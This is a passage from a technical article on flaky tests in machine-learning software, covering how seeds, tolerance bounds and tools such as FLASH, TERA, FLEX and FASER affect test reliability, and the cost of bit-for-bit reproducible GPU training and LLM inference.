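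One of their examples is a test from Garage, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The test trains an agent to play a game called CartPole using DQN, an algorithm in which a network learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point for every step until the pole falls, up to 200. After 50,000 training steps, the test requires an average score above 20.

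At each training step, the agent has some probability of taking a random action instead of the one its network rates highest. Otherwise it might never discover that another action is better. These random actions change what the agent experiences and therefore what it learns, so the final score varies between runs of the same code. The test fails when the score is below 20, which sometimes happens.

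Lowering the bound would reduce these false alarms, but many agents that have learned nothing already pass the test, because pushing the cart at random keeps the pole up for a little over 20 steps on average.

The table shows how developers repaired the 75 cases. Four cases had two repairs each, so the total is 79.

| Repair | All causes | Algorithmic non-determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Change the assertion bound | 15 | 14 |
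| Correct the test | 13 | 2 |
| Fix the seed | 12 | 11 |
| Remove or disable the test | 10 | 5 |
| Rerun the test automatically after a failure | 10 | 9 |
| Correct the code under test | 9 | 0 |
| Change the training length or other test settings | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 49 |

Changing the bound was narrowly the most common repair. In CleverHans, a library of attacks on image classifiers, one test required a classifier's accuracy on manipulated images to stay below 0.06. Accuracy occasionally exceeded this limit, so the developers raised it to 0.07.

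Of the 49 repairs for algorithmic non-determinism, 28 changed the bound, added automatic reruns or removed the test. All of these changes make it easier to miss a fault. In AllenNLP, a language-processing library, the developers let one test run up to three times and count it as passed if any run passes. A fault that makes such a test fail half the time will go undetected 87.5% of the time.

Nine repairs corrected the code under test, so in those cases the flaky test had revealed a real fault. In GPyTorch, a library for statistical models, the loss calculation sometimes produced an undefined value that the code didn't handle. None of the nine is classified under algorithmic non-determinism, but this is partly because the researchers would naturally put a failure in another category once developers had traced it to a fault in the code. Developers don't yet know the category when they first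 see an intermittent failure.

### Approximate assertions in the libraries themselves

The projects in that study depend on a few large libraries, whose own tests have the same difficulty. In *A Study of Oracle Approximations in Testing Deep Learning Libraries*, Nejadgholi and Yang examined the 2018 versions of TensorFlow, PyTorch, Theano and Keras and counted assertions that accept any result close enough to the expected one. These made up 5% of all assertions in PyTorch, 16% in TensorFlow, 17% in Theano and 25% in Keras. About 71% of TensorFlow's tests contained at least one, compared with 9% of PyTorch's.

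Many of these assertions allow for rounding error, not random training. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so even a deterministic calculation rarely matches its expected value exactly. Other assertions check random results. One Keras test draws zeros and ones with equal probability and requires their average to be within 0.015 of 0.5.

The expected values came from several kinds of oracle. Developers had written the expected value into the test in 27% to 73% of sampled cases, depending on the library. The other tests calculated it, for example with a simple version of the same function, a related function in the same library, or another library. Theano's tests used another library in 27% of the sampled cases. Another library used this way is a pseudo-oracle in Weyuker's sense, and it makes the test depend on software that the developers don't control. TensorFlow's developers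 had to loosen the tolerance in one test after an update to Keras.

Nejadgholi and Yang also read the changes to approximate assertions in one directory of TensorFlow tests and reran some of the old versions. Ten changes loosened a tolerance to stop failures, and one tightened a tolerance. The old limits may have been too strict, so this doesn't prove that the new ones were too loose. But developers get much more information about bounds that are too tight than about bounds that are too loose, because only the tight ones cause failures that somebody has to investigate.

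### FLASH: rerunning a test until its results settle

Dutta and colleagues built a tool called FLASH to find flaky tests before they interrupt anyone's work. It runs a test repeatedly with different seeds and records the value that the assertion checks. After 30 runs, it compares the first 10% of the values, $a$, with the last 50%, $b$:

$$z = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}}$$

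Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the two averages. If $z$ is small, the values have settled and FLASH stops. Otherwise it does ten more runs and checks again, up to 500 runs. It reports the assertion as flaky if any run failed, or if the distribution of the recorded values implies too high a probability of failure. It also reports which seeds led to failures, so developers can repeat them.

This stopping rule, the Geweke diagnostic, was designed for simulations in which each value depends on the one before, where a drifting average means the simulation needs to run longer. Test runs with fresh seeds are independent, so their average should not drift, and a small $z$ gives little information about rare failures. One known flaky test failed once in 270 runs. If that is its true failure rate, 30 runs would include a failure only about 11% of the time. Dutta and colleagues had to use a stricter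 limit on $z$ to detect this test and two others.

The researchers ran FLASH on 17 of the 20 projects, which had 3,166 approximate assertions. It needed 45 runs per assertion on average, and 32 assertions failed at least once. Of these, 21 were either already known to be flaky or failed because of the researchers' setup. The other 11 were previously unknown flaky tests, and the developers confirmed 10 of them. On older versions of the code, FLASH also detected 11 flaky tests that developers had since fixed.

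Four of the new flaky tests were in AllenNLP. Three of them train a model and check that its F1 score, which combines two kinds of error into a number from 0 to 1, is above 0. This is the weakest requirement possible, but FLASH found a seed for each test that gave a score of 0. The developers agreed that a correct program can score 0 when the data contain no examples of what the model is looking for, and they allowed these tests to rerun.

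### How many tests depend on their seeds

For 2,785 of the 3,077 assertions that FLASH could run, it recorded the same value every time despite changing the seeds. Dutta and colleagues suspect that the developers had set fixed seeds inside the tests, which FLASH doesn't override. Some of these assertions probably check calculations that involve no random numbers, so the figure isn't a count of assertions with fixed seeds.

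In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) tested the effect of seeds in 114 machine-learning projects. Their tool, XSEED, deletes the instructions that set seeds and runs every test repeatedly with and without them. They identified 461 tests that failed without their seeds, an average of four per project. More tests than this must set a seed, because the count excludes those that pass with or without one.

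A test can fail without its seed because its bound is so tight that a correct program's result sometimes falls outside it, or because it requires one exact number. PySyft, a library for training on data that stays with its owners, has a test that requires an exact number. The original version trained a small network for six iterations and required the loss to fall. The loss occasionally didn't fall, so the developers set the seed to 42, reduced the training to two iterations and required the final loss to equal 0.18085284531116486. Almost any other seed would make this test fail, even if the code is correct.

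For 42 of the 461 tests, the researchers tried to replace the seed with another fix, such as a different bound or different training settings. Developers had accepted 19 of these fixes when the paper appeared.

### Arguments for and against fixed seeds

The main argument for a fixed seed is that it makes a test's result depend on the code rather than on chance. A test that passed yesterday and fails today then points to something that changed in between, and the developer can repeat the failure while looking for the cause. This works only if the run is repeatable, which it may not be on a GPU.

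A fixed seed also allows a much more sensitive check. In the earlier accuracy example, no bound could reliably detect a fault that caused four more errors per thousand images, because accuracy varied too much between runs. But such a fault would almost certainly change the exact loss of a fixed-seed run. PySyft's final test detects changes better than the original version did, but it no longer checks whether training reduces the loss.

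The drawback is that harmless changes make the test fail too. PsyNeuLink, a library for modelling the brain, has a test that adds random noise to a calculation and compares the result with one stored value. Its developers had to update the stored value several times because the sequence of random numbers had changed, even though the seed had not. Dutta and colleagues proposed a wider tolerance based on results from many seeds. The developers refused because they wanted the test to fail in these cases, so that they could examine every failure and update the stored value if their code hadn't caused it.

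That policy is reasonable for a team with time to investigate each failure, but updating the stored value can become a habit. If a real fault changes the result in the same week as a harmless edit, the developer may accept both changes at once.

The more serious objection to a fixed seed is that the test checks only one of the many random sequences that users will encounter. If a fault shows up with 5% of seeds, a test with one fixed seed has a 95% chance of never finding it, however often it runs. With a fresh seed each time, 50 runs have a 92% chance of finding it.

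A fixed seed hid a problem in Geomstats, a geometry library. One of its tests picks a random point in a space and checks that the library classifies the point as being in that space, within a tolerance of 0.000001. When Dutta and colleagues removed the seeds, the test sometimes failed with TensorFlow but always passed with the other two numerical libraries that Geomstats supports. TensorFlow stores numbers with less precision by default, so a valid point could fall outside the tolerance. The developers accepted a looser tolerance of 0.0001.

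A test can also depend on a random sequence that nobody chose. In torchvision, PyTorch's image library, an early test set the seed, and later tests continued from the resulting generator state. When the developers made the tests independent, some of them began to fail. In a discussion that Lightrun reposted as *pytorch vision fix flaky tests that are recently popping up*, one developer recommends running each of these tests with 100 or 1,000 seeds. If the failure rate is reasonable, the test can have a fixed seed; otherwise, someone should look for the cause.

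This compromise gives the project a stable test and some evidence that the chosen seed isn't hiding a common failure. The evidence applies only to the version of the code that was checked, so developers should repeat the check after a substantial change. They can instead use a new seed in every run and record it. This lets them reproduce a failure without always testing the same random sequence, but they still have to deal with false alarms.

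### TERA: shorter tests with a limit on flakiness

Testing with many seeds requires an assertion bound that correct code usually meets. Dutta (2023) explains in *Randomness-Aware Testing of Machine Learning-Based Systems* that the mathematical guarantees for training algorithms are mostly too loose to provide one, hold only as training time approaches infinity, or need strong assumptions about the data. Developers therefore guess the bound. According to Dutta, methods that replace these guesses with measurements have improved more than 200 tests in more than 60 open-source libraries.

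One way to make a test pass reliably is to train for longer than necessary, but this makes testing slow. Dutta, Selvam and colleagues (2021), in *TERA*, found that tests of random algorithms sometimes take more than 80% of a project's total testing time. Their tool searches for training settings $x$ that make the test faster without making it too flaky:

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}[\text{time}(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{pass} \mid x) \ge 0.99$$

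TERA tries some settings, runs the test several times with each, and measures the average time. It estimates the probability of passing from the distribution of the values in the assertion, as FLASH does. It then chooses the next settings using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and picks the settings with the greatest expected improvement.

One example comes from ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in games. The original test trains an agent for up to 10,000 steps, requires a reward above 0.8 and takes 90 seconds. The researchers used TERA to adjust three settings. It set the number of steps to 2,300, reduced the batch size from 16 to 4 and raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.023. The new test takes less than 15 seconds.

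The researchers tried TERA on 160 tests from 15 projects. It found faster settings for 133, and the changed tests ran 2.23 times as fast on average. By the time the paper appeared, developers had accepted the changes to 24 tests.

Shorter training could make a test worse at finding faults, so Dutta and colleagues planted faults in the code and compared the share detected before and after shortening the training. The share rose slightly on average, and in ML-Agents it went from 61.2% to 62.4%. The faster tests also detected the faults behind all 12 past failures that the researchers examined. Shorter training helped tests catch small faults that longer training would have made up for, but it made them miss faults whose effects took many steps to become visible.

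Even if each test passes 99% of the time, a suite of 50 independent tests would raise a false alarm in about 39% of its runs. The true pass rate may also be a little below 99%, because TERA picks the fastest settings using many noisy estimates and may choose settings whose pass rate was overestimated.

Flaky tests often don't fail independently. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025), which covers software in general, reports that 75% of flaky tests fail as part of a cluster, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. Several flaky tests can therefore fail at once, and a developer is more likely to mistake that for a real fault than a single failure.

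### FLEX: estimating results more extreme than any observed

A developer can change the assertion bound instead of the training. The most extreme value in a few dozen runs is a poor bound, because a later run may well go beyond it. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) uses extreme value theory to choose the bound. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the size of floods larger than any on record.

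Suppose that a test requires a result $X$, such as an error, to stay below a bound. FLEX picks a threshold $T$ and looks only at the runs in which $X$ is greater than $T$. For a large class of distributions, if $T$ is high enough, the excess $y = X - T$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$G(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 + \dfrac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} & \text{if } \xi \ne 0 \\[2ex] 1 - e^{-y/\sigma} & \text{if } \xi = 0 \end{cases}$$

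$G(y)$ is the probability that the excess is at most $y$. The scale $\sigma$ sets how far the tail extends, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly it thins out. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a largest possible value. If $\xi$ is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy, and extreme results are much more common.

Let $\zeta$ be the share of runs above $T$, and let $p$ be the false-alarm rate that the developer will accept. A correct program exceeds the bound $b$ with probability $\zeta\,[1 - G(b - T)]$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives

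$$b = T + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right] \quad (\xi \ne 0), \qquad b = T + \sigma \ln\frac{\zeta}{p} \quad (\xi = 0)$$

The main example in the FLEX paper is a test from pyPESTO, a library for estimating model parameters. The test draws 1,000 random samples with one of the library's algorithms and measures how far their distribution is from the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It required a distance below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. FLEX fitted an exponential tail to the results of 100 runs and proposed raising the bound to 0.2, for a pass rate of 99.9%.

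The formula shows how this works. Take $T = 0.1$, so that $\zeta$ is 17/500, or 0.034, and let $\sigma$ be 0.028, a value that fits the published results. Then

$$b = 0.1 + 0.028 \ln\frac{0.034}{0.001} \approx 0.20$$

For a pass rate of 99.99%, the same calculation gives 0.26, and FLEX's estimate was 0.3. The researchers later ran the test a million times and found that 0.2 matched the measured 99.9% limit. The developers accepted the new bound.

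Few developers could repeat a test a million times to check a bound, and the estimate is sensitive to the shape of the tail. Increasing $\xi$ from 0 to 0.2, with the other numbers unchanged, would raise the 99.99% bound from 0.26 to 0.41. With 50 results in the tail, the fewest that FLEX uses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14, so an error of 0.2 would not be unusual.

FLEX takes some precautions. It starts with 100 runs and adds 50 at a time, up to 3,000, until a statistical test finds no significant mismatch between the tail and the formula. If the tail is heavy or never fits, FLEX estimates a bound from the most extreme observed results or recommends automatic reruns. If a correct program fails a fraction $q$ of the time, the number of attempts needed for a pass rate of $C$ is

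$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln q} \right\rceil$$

For pyPESTO's original bound, $q$ is 0.034, and a pass rate of 99.9% would take up to three attempts.

Dutta and colleagues applied FLEX to 35 flaky tests from 21 projects. It proposed repairs for 28: a bound from the fitted tail for 17, a bound from observed extremes for two, and automatic reruns for nine. For the other seven, the existing bound was at least as loose as the one FLEX computed. The researchers submitted 19 repairs to developers, who had accepted nine, rejected six and not answered the other four when the paper appeared.

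The rejections show the main danger of this method, which relies on the code being correct. Hummingbird, a Microsoft library that converts trained models between formats, has tests that compare a model's predictions before and after conversion. For one of them, FLEX proposed raising the permitted difference from 0.00001 to about 3.27. The developers realised that such large differences pointed to a real fault, so they rejected two of the repairs and later corrected several problems with numerical precision. In Gensim, a library for analysing text, a rejected repair led to the discovery of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first. At least three of the 19 submitted repairs would therefore have hidden a real fault if accepted.

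One accepted repair also looks doubtful. In zfit, a library for fitting statistical models, a test compares two sets of random samples and requires a p-value above $10^{-6}$. If both sets came from the same distribution, as the test expects, a p-value that low should occur about once in a million runs. One occurred within about 500 runs, so either the sampling or the comparison was probably wrong. FLEX proposed lowering the bound to $10^{-8}$. The developers chose $10^{-7}$ and said they would like to find out later why the p-values were so low.

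### FASER: tightening bounds that are too loose

FLEX reduces false alarms without measuring how many more faults the test will miss. In *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues measure both false alarms and missed faults, and use the results to tighten bounds. Their tool first removes any fixed seeds and runs the test 100 times to see how the correct program's results vary. It then plants faults in the code that the test runs. Some are standard changes, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus. Others swap two similar library functions, such as those that create tables of zeros and tables of ones.

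FASER runs the test 100 times with each planted fault that doesn't crash it. It keeps the faults that significantly change the distribution of results, because the test has some chance of detecting those. For a bound $\theta$ and $K$ such faults, the mutation score is the average probability of a failure:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(X_i > \theta)$$

where $X_i$ is the result with fault $i$. If $p(\theta)$ is the probability that the correct program passes, FASER looks for the bound that maximises

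$$\alpha\,p(\theta) + (1 - \alpha)\,f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(\theta) > 0.99$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of avoiding false alarms and detecting faults. FASER tries several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the bound that detects the most faults while meeting the 99% requirement.

A hundred runs are too few to measure a 1% failure rate directly, so FASER calculates a cautious upper limit from the mean and standard deviation. If the results pass a check for normality, or have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the probability of a result $k$ or more standard deviations above the mean is taken to be at most

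$$\frac{1}{6k^2}$$

For a limit of 1%, $k$ has to be at least 4.1. For other distributions FASER uses a version of Cantelli's inequality, which raises $k$ to almost 10.

For example, another CleverHans test attacks a classifier by slightly altering its inputs and measures how often the classifier's answer stays the same. The developers required this share to be below 0.5, but it never exceeded 0.24 in 100 runs of the correct code. Of the 62 faults that FASER planted, 13 significantly changed the results. One of them moved the attack's starting point, which made the attack less effective, but the share still stayed below 0.5. The table compares the original bound with two alternatives.

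| Bound | Estimated probability that correct code passes | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original) | above 99% | 77% |
| 0.29 (chosen by FASER) | 99% | 88% |
| 0.18 | 84% | 95% |

Xia and colleagues studied 87 tests from 22 projects that had passed every preliminary run. FASER could raise the mutation score of 23 tests by at least five points, and the average score for these 23 rose from 36% to 52%. In the most extreme case, a test in ParlAI, a library for dialogue systems, went from detecting none of the planted faults to a score of 26%.

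The improvement is substantial, but in the average repaired test, almost half of the runs with a planted fault still pass, partly because the limits are cautious. In the earlier accuracy example, a bound 4.1 standard deviations below the mean would be about 0.940, and the faulty program would pass almost every time. FASER can correct a bound that is far too loose, but a single run still won't reliably detect small faults.

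The caution seems justified, however. The researchers ran ten of the repaired tests 10,000 times each. The average pass rate was 99.88%, and the worst test passed 99.64% of the time, failing about 36 times. If its results were exactly normal, with a bound 4.1 standard deviations from the true mean, it would probably not have failed at all.

When the paper appeared, developers had accepted 14 of the 19 proposed changes and rejected none. This is a better record than FLEX's, though five changes were still awaiting an answer. The developers of DeepChem, a library for chemistry and biology, accepted one change after discussing it at a meeting. They had chosen loose bounds because earlier false alarms had wasted their time.

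Over thousands of later runs, only two of the 14 accepted tests failed. One failed because of a faulty code change, as intended. The other failed after a code change shifted the distribution of correct results, and the developers adjusted the bound. Developers therefore need to remeasure a measured bound when the program's normal behaviour changes.

### From small library tests to larger models

Dutta and Misailovic worked on the flaky-test study, the seed study and all three tools. They drew most of the projects from the same pool of open-source Python libraries, usually with more than ten stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The results are therefore not independent of one another, and they may not apply to the private code of companies that train large models.

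The models in these tests are also very small. Xia and colleagues excluded tests that needed a GPU and stopped any run after five minutes. Even so, FASER took about 100 hours of processor time per test, which cost an estimated $2.55. The cost grows in proportion to the training time. The CleverHans example, with 62 planted faults and 100 runs for each version of the code, could require 6,300 runs. If each run trained a model for an hour, choosing that bound would take almost nine months on a single machine.

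## Trials of repeatable training and what they cost

A fixed-seed test can isolate a code change only if unchanged code gives the same result twice, and on a GPU it often doesn't. Engineers can now make repeated training runs match down to the last bit of every weight, but training then takes from about 2% longer to several times as long, depending on what may change between the runs.

### Why the order of additions matters

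Computers round the result of nearly every addition. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 16,777,216. Around 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

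The differences in training are usually much smaller. Warden's *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks* gives an example of adding 1 and two copies of 0.00000005. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, while adding them to each other first gives 1.00000012. But an error in the last digit is enough to affect the trained model, because changing one bit of one initial weight can alter it about as much as using a new seed.

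A GPU splits a long sum, such as the gradient over a batch, among many threads. Some routines use atomic addition, in which each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Finishing times depend on factors such as the contents of the memory cache, so the order of the additions varies. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes a small network with one such operation. That operation alone made the trained models differ, and replacing it with a deterministic version removed all the variation.

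Parallel threads don't always make results vary between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and getting identical results every time. Many routines combine the threads' results in a fixed order, regardless of which thread finishes first.

The choice of routine can also vary. GPU libraries often time several routines for the same operation and keep the fastest. If two are almost equally fast, a small delay can change which one the library keeps, and therefore the order in which numbers are added.

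Parallel data loading is another source of variation. Several processes prepare the training examples, and a program that takes examples as they become ready may receive them in a different order each time. Order matters even within a batch. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), put all 50,000 training images into a single batch so that shuffling could not change the mathematical result. Ten networks trained this way still gave different predictions because shuffling changed the order in which numbers were added.

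Ordinary processors have the same problem. Xiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Nondeterministic Impact of CPU Multithreading on Training Deep Learning Systems*, trained five open-source projects without a GPU. With fixed seeds, three gave identical results across runs with the same number of threads, but different results when that number changed.

### How to make a run repeat bit for bit

A developer who wants exact repetition has to control the random numbers, the routines, the data order and the environment.

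Setting every seed controls the random numbers on one machine. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed gives different numbers on different kinds of hardware, such as NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. Their library calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the thousandth number is the same on every device. This could also help with regression tests, because if each part of a program has its own set of positions, an extra draw in one part can't shift the draws in another.

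The developer then has to turn off the automatic choice of routines and select deterministic ones. A PyTorch setting selects them and stops the program with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

The order of the data should not depend on the number of GPUs, but with most data loaders it does. Donaghy and colleagues split their training text into numbered pieces whose order depends only on the seed and the data. Piece 6 goes to GPU 2 when there are four GPUs and to GPU 0 when there are three, but each training step uses the same pieces either way.

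Finally, the developer has to record the environment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that language models gave bit-for-bit identical outputs when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs all stayed the same. Major updates to the GPU routines changed the models' internal values by 1% to 5%. Many projects don't record enough to repeat a run. Of the 245 open-source projects Xiao and colleagues examined, 90.6% stated software requirements but only 22.0% mentioned hardware.

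Even a full list of software versions may not be enough to reproduce a model. In *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that the two ways a program can load the Keras library gave different models in newer versions of Keras, although each way gave repeatable results.

### Early trials on image classifiers

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the same seeds 50 times and with different seeds another 50 times. The standard deviation with the same seeds was 74% of that with different seeds for accuracy, and 87% for the loss. They concluded that GPU randomness matters much more than the initial weights or the order of the batches.

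That conclusion is too strong. When sources of randomness are independent, their variances add, rather than their standard deviations, and the ratio of the variances for accuracy is only 55%. Even the 55% isn't the GPU's share, since either source alone can produce most of the spread. The 74% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 98% at 50 runs per group.

The published standard deviations also look odd. Those for accuracy are 0.020 and 0.027, which would mean two to three percentage points, far more than other researchers found for similar networks. Those for loss are only about 0.003. The accuracy and loss labels may have been switched, but the finding would still hold because both ratios are high.

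Zhuang and colleagues separated the sources of randomness more carefully. They trained networks with varying seeds and ordinary GPU routines, then with only the routines made deterministic, and then with only the seeds fixed. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, on one type of GPU.

| Network and data | Free seeds, ordinary routines | Free seeds, deterministic routines | Fixed seeds, ordinary routines |
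|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 50 layers, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each figure comes from only ten models, or five for ImageNet. With ten, the true value could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one, so most differences within a row mean little. Disagreement between models gives a clearer result. Pairs of ImageNet models disagreed on 14.89% of images when only the seeds varied and on 14.68% when only the GPU computation did, so removing one source of randomness did almost nothing to reduce disagreement.

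The team also tested TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, which are deterministic by design. Accuracy did not vary between runs when the seeds were fixed, but it varied about as much as on GPUs when the seeds were free to change.

Zhuang and colleagues compared GPU time over 100 training steps with and without deterministic routines. Across ten common image networks, deterministic training took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long as normal training. A test network with 7-by-7-pixel filters slowed the most, taking 7.5 times as long on the oldest GPU and about twice as long on the newest. The paper's figure of 746% overhead for the worst case includes the normal training time, so the extra time is 646%. Deterministic mode is slower because it leaves the library fewer routines to choose from.

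### Recording the randomness instead of fixing it

Chen and colleagues interviewed 20 developers and scientists at Huawei, who objected to fixed seeds because random tests expose more problems. But without fixed seeds, they couldn't reproduce the problems they found.

Chen and colleagues' tool records the randomness in a training run so that the run can be replayed. A program gets its first random bytes by requesting them from the operating system. The tool intercepts these requests during training and saves the bytes to a file. During a replay, it returns the saved bytes instead of new ones. The file takes up only 13 to 38 kilobytes, and the developer doesn't have to find every place in the code that needs a seed.

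Recording doesn't control the GPU, so the researchers also replaced non-deterministic routines with deterministic ones. They tested the combination on the same six image classifiers that Pham and colleagues used, running each setup 16 times in eight pairs. The two models in each pair gave identical predictions for every test image. A seventh model, which Huawei uses to forecast energy consumption, still varied because the standard replacements didn't cover one function. An experimental replacement for that function removed the variation.

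Recording and replaying added no significant time, but the deterministic routines made training take 24% longer for ResNet56 and more than twice as long for the WideResNet, which went from 7.1 hours to 15.0. A replay also has the same weakness as a fixed seed, because an extra random draw in the code shifts all the later ones.

### Deterministic language models in 2025 and 2026

These trials used one GPU at a time. Large language models train on many GPUs, which adds another level of sums whose order can change. Some large training systems can still run deterministically with little slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic routines for all of training. Each group of threads now adds to its own total instead of a shared one, and the program combines these totals in a fixed order. DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" and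 uses the repeatability to find hardware and software faults and to investigate sudden jumps in the loss.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported overhead of 2% for repeatable training in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for large-scale training. Single operations can slow down much more. According to *DASH* (2026), making one step of the gradient calculation deterministic cut its speed by up to 37.9%, though better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast.

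A trained model's answers can also vary, even at temperature zero. A chatbot's server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests affects how its routines split up their sums, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the chatbot. Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Willison, identifies this as the main cause of varying answers. In one experiment, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. With routines whose results don't depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were the same, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In a speed test, these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Detent* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer this kind of repeatable mode.

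### Repeating a run on different hardware

With its 2% overhead, Megatron Core repeats a training run exactly only when the GPUs are arranged in the same way. An outsider who wants to check a run will rarely have the same equipment, and fixing the order of additions isn't enough to reproduce the run on different hardware. For example, some chips calculate $a \times b + c$ in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition.

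Donaghy and colleagues dealt with such differences with RepOps, a library introduced in *Verde* (2025) that gives the same result on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. They used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 28 days on 48 GPUs.

They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a short fingerprint of the program's state after every step. An auditor can repeat a step on a single machine and check that the fingerprint matches. At the published speed, one of the original GPUs would need about 15 minutes per step and 2.4 years for the whole run, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps.

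Training OPEN-1B was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than training with ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of GPUs, even though OPEN-1B used a faster, less precise number format. With the same format, the reproducible version was 12 times slower on eight GPUs. Because of the slowdown, the team could train on only a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2, a similar open model, and OPEN-1B scored lower on benchmarks.

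Rhyner and colleagues found a way to get repeatable results with less computation in a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. The order of additions affects a sum only if the computer has to round along the way. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1,000,000 + 1 − 1,000,000 gives 1 in any order, because every intermediate result fits into 24 binary digits. Products of 4-bit numbers are so simple that 99.2% of the sums in the team's matrix multiplications also fit. Their system, CertiSum, checks whether a sum is certain to fit. If it is, CertiSum keeps the fast routine's result. Otherwise, it calculates the sum exactly.

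With CertiSum, an 8-billion-weight model trained identically on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs for 200 steps. On the AMD GPUs, it also trained identically when the researchers divided the work differently. CertiSum made training steps 12% to 61% longer for larger inputs and up to 77% longer for smaller ones. The tests were short, but the method is exact by design, so longer runs should also match unless the implementation has a fault.

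### Making training less sensitive to chance

A repeatable program can still be very sensitive to its seed. On TPUs, repeated runs with the same seed gave identical results, but runs with different seeds varied as much as usual. Making a program less sensitive requires changing the training method or the model. Learning-rate warm-up and wider networks help somewhat. Zhuang and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, reduced the standard deviation of a small network's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 points.

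Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to be Reproducible*, tried to reduce the variation by changing the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_s\,\bigl|L_{\text{CE}} - L_{\text{prev}}\bigr| + \lambda_v V$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $L_{\text{prev}}$ is its value in the previous epoch. $V$ measures how much the network's scores for the correct label vary among images of the same class in a batch. The constants $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_v$ set the strength of the two penalties.

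The first penalty mostly changes the size of the training steps. If the loss is lower than in the previous epoch, the penalty's gradient points against the usual one, which multiplies the usual gradient by $1 - \lambda_s$. If the loss is higher, the factor is $1 + \lambda_s$. With $\lambda_s = 0.1$, the gradient is 10% smaller when the loss has fallen and 10% larger when it has risen.

Ahmed and colleagues trained six combinations of network and dataset with 20 seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy fell in all six, by 12% to 77%, and average accuracy hardly changed. But in a seventh combination, a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation rose by about 15%. Results were also mixed for three forecasting models, one of which became more variable in two out of three tests.

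There are reasons to doubt the largest improvements. For a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.08 points in the main results, but the average fell only from 0.207 to 0.189 when the researchers drew groups of 15 from a pool of 20 such models. They also seem to have chosen $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_v$ using the test images, which favours settings that looked stable by luck.

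The 77% reduction in spread, from 0.30 to 0.07 points, is hard to reconcile with Jordan's finding that runs make their mistakes almost independently from image to image. If that finding held here, a spread of 0.07 points on 10,000 test images would mean that only about 1% of images are classified correctly by one run and wrongly by another, although the network gets 32% of them wrong. Measuring how often the models disagreed would have shown whether training had become that consistent.

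Averaging the predictions of several models is a more predictable method. As with accuracy scores, averaging the probabilities from $k$ independent runs divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$. Suppose models give a cat photograph an average probability of 0.56 for "cat", with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the only other label is "dog". If the probabilities are roughly normal, a single model will choose "dog" in 27% of runs, and the average of five models will do so in 9%.

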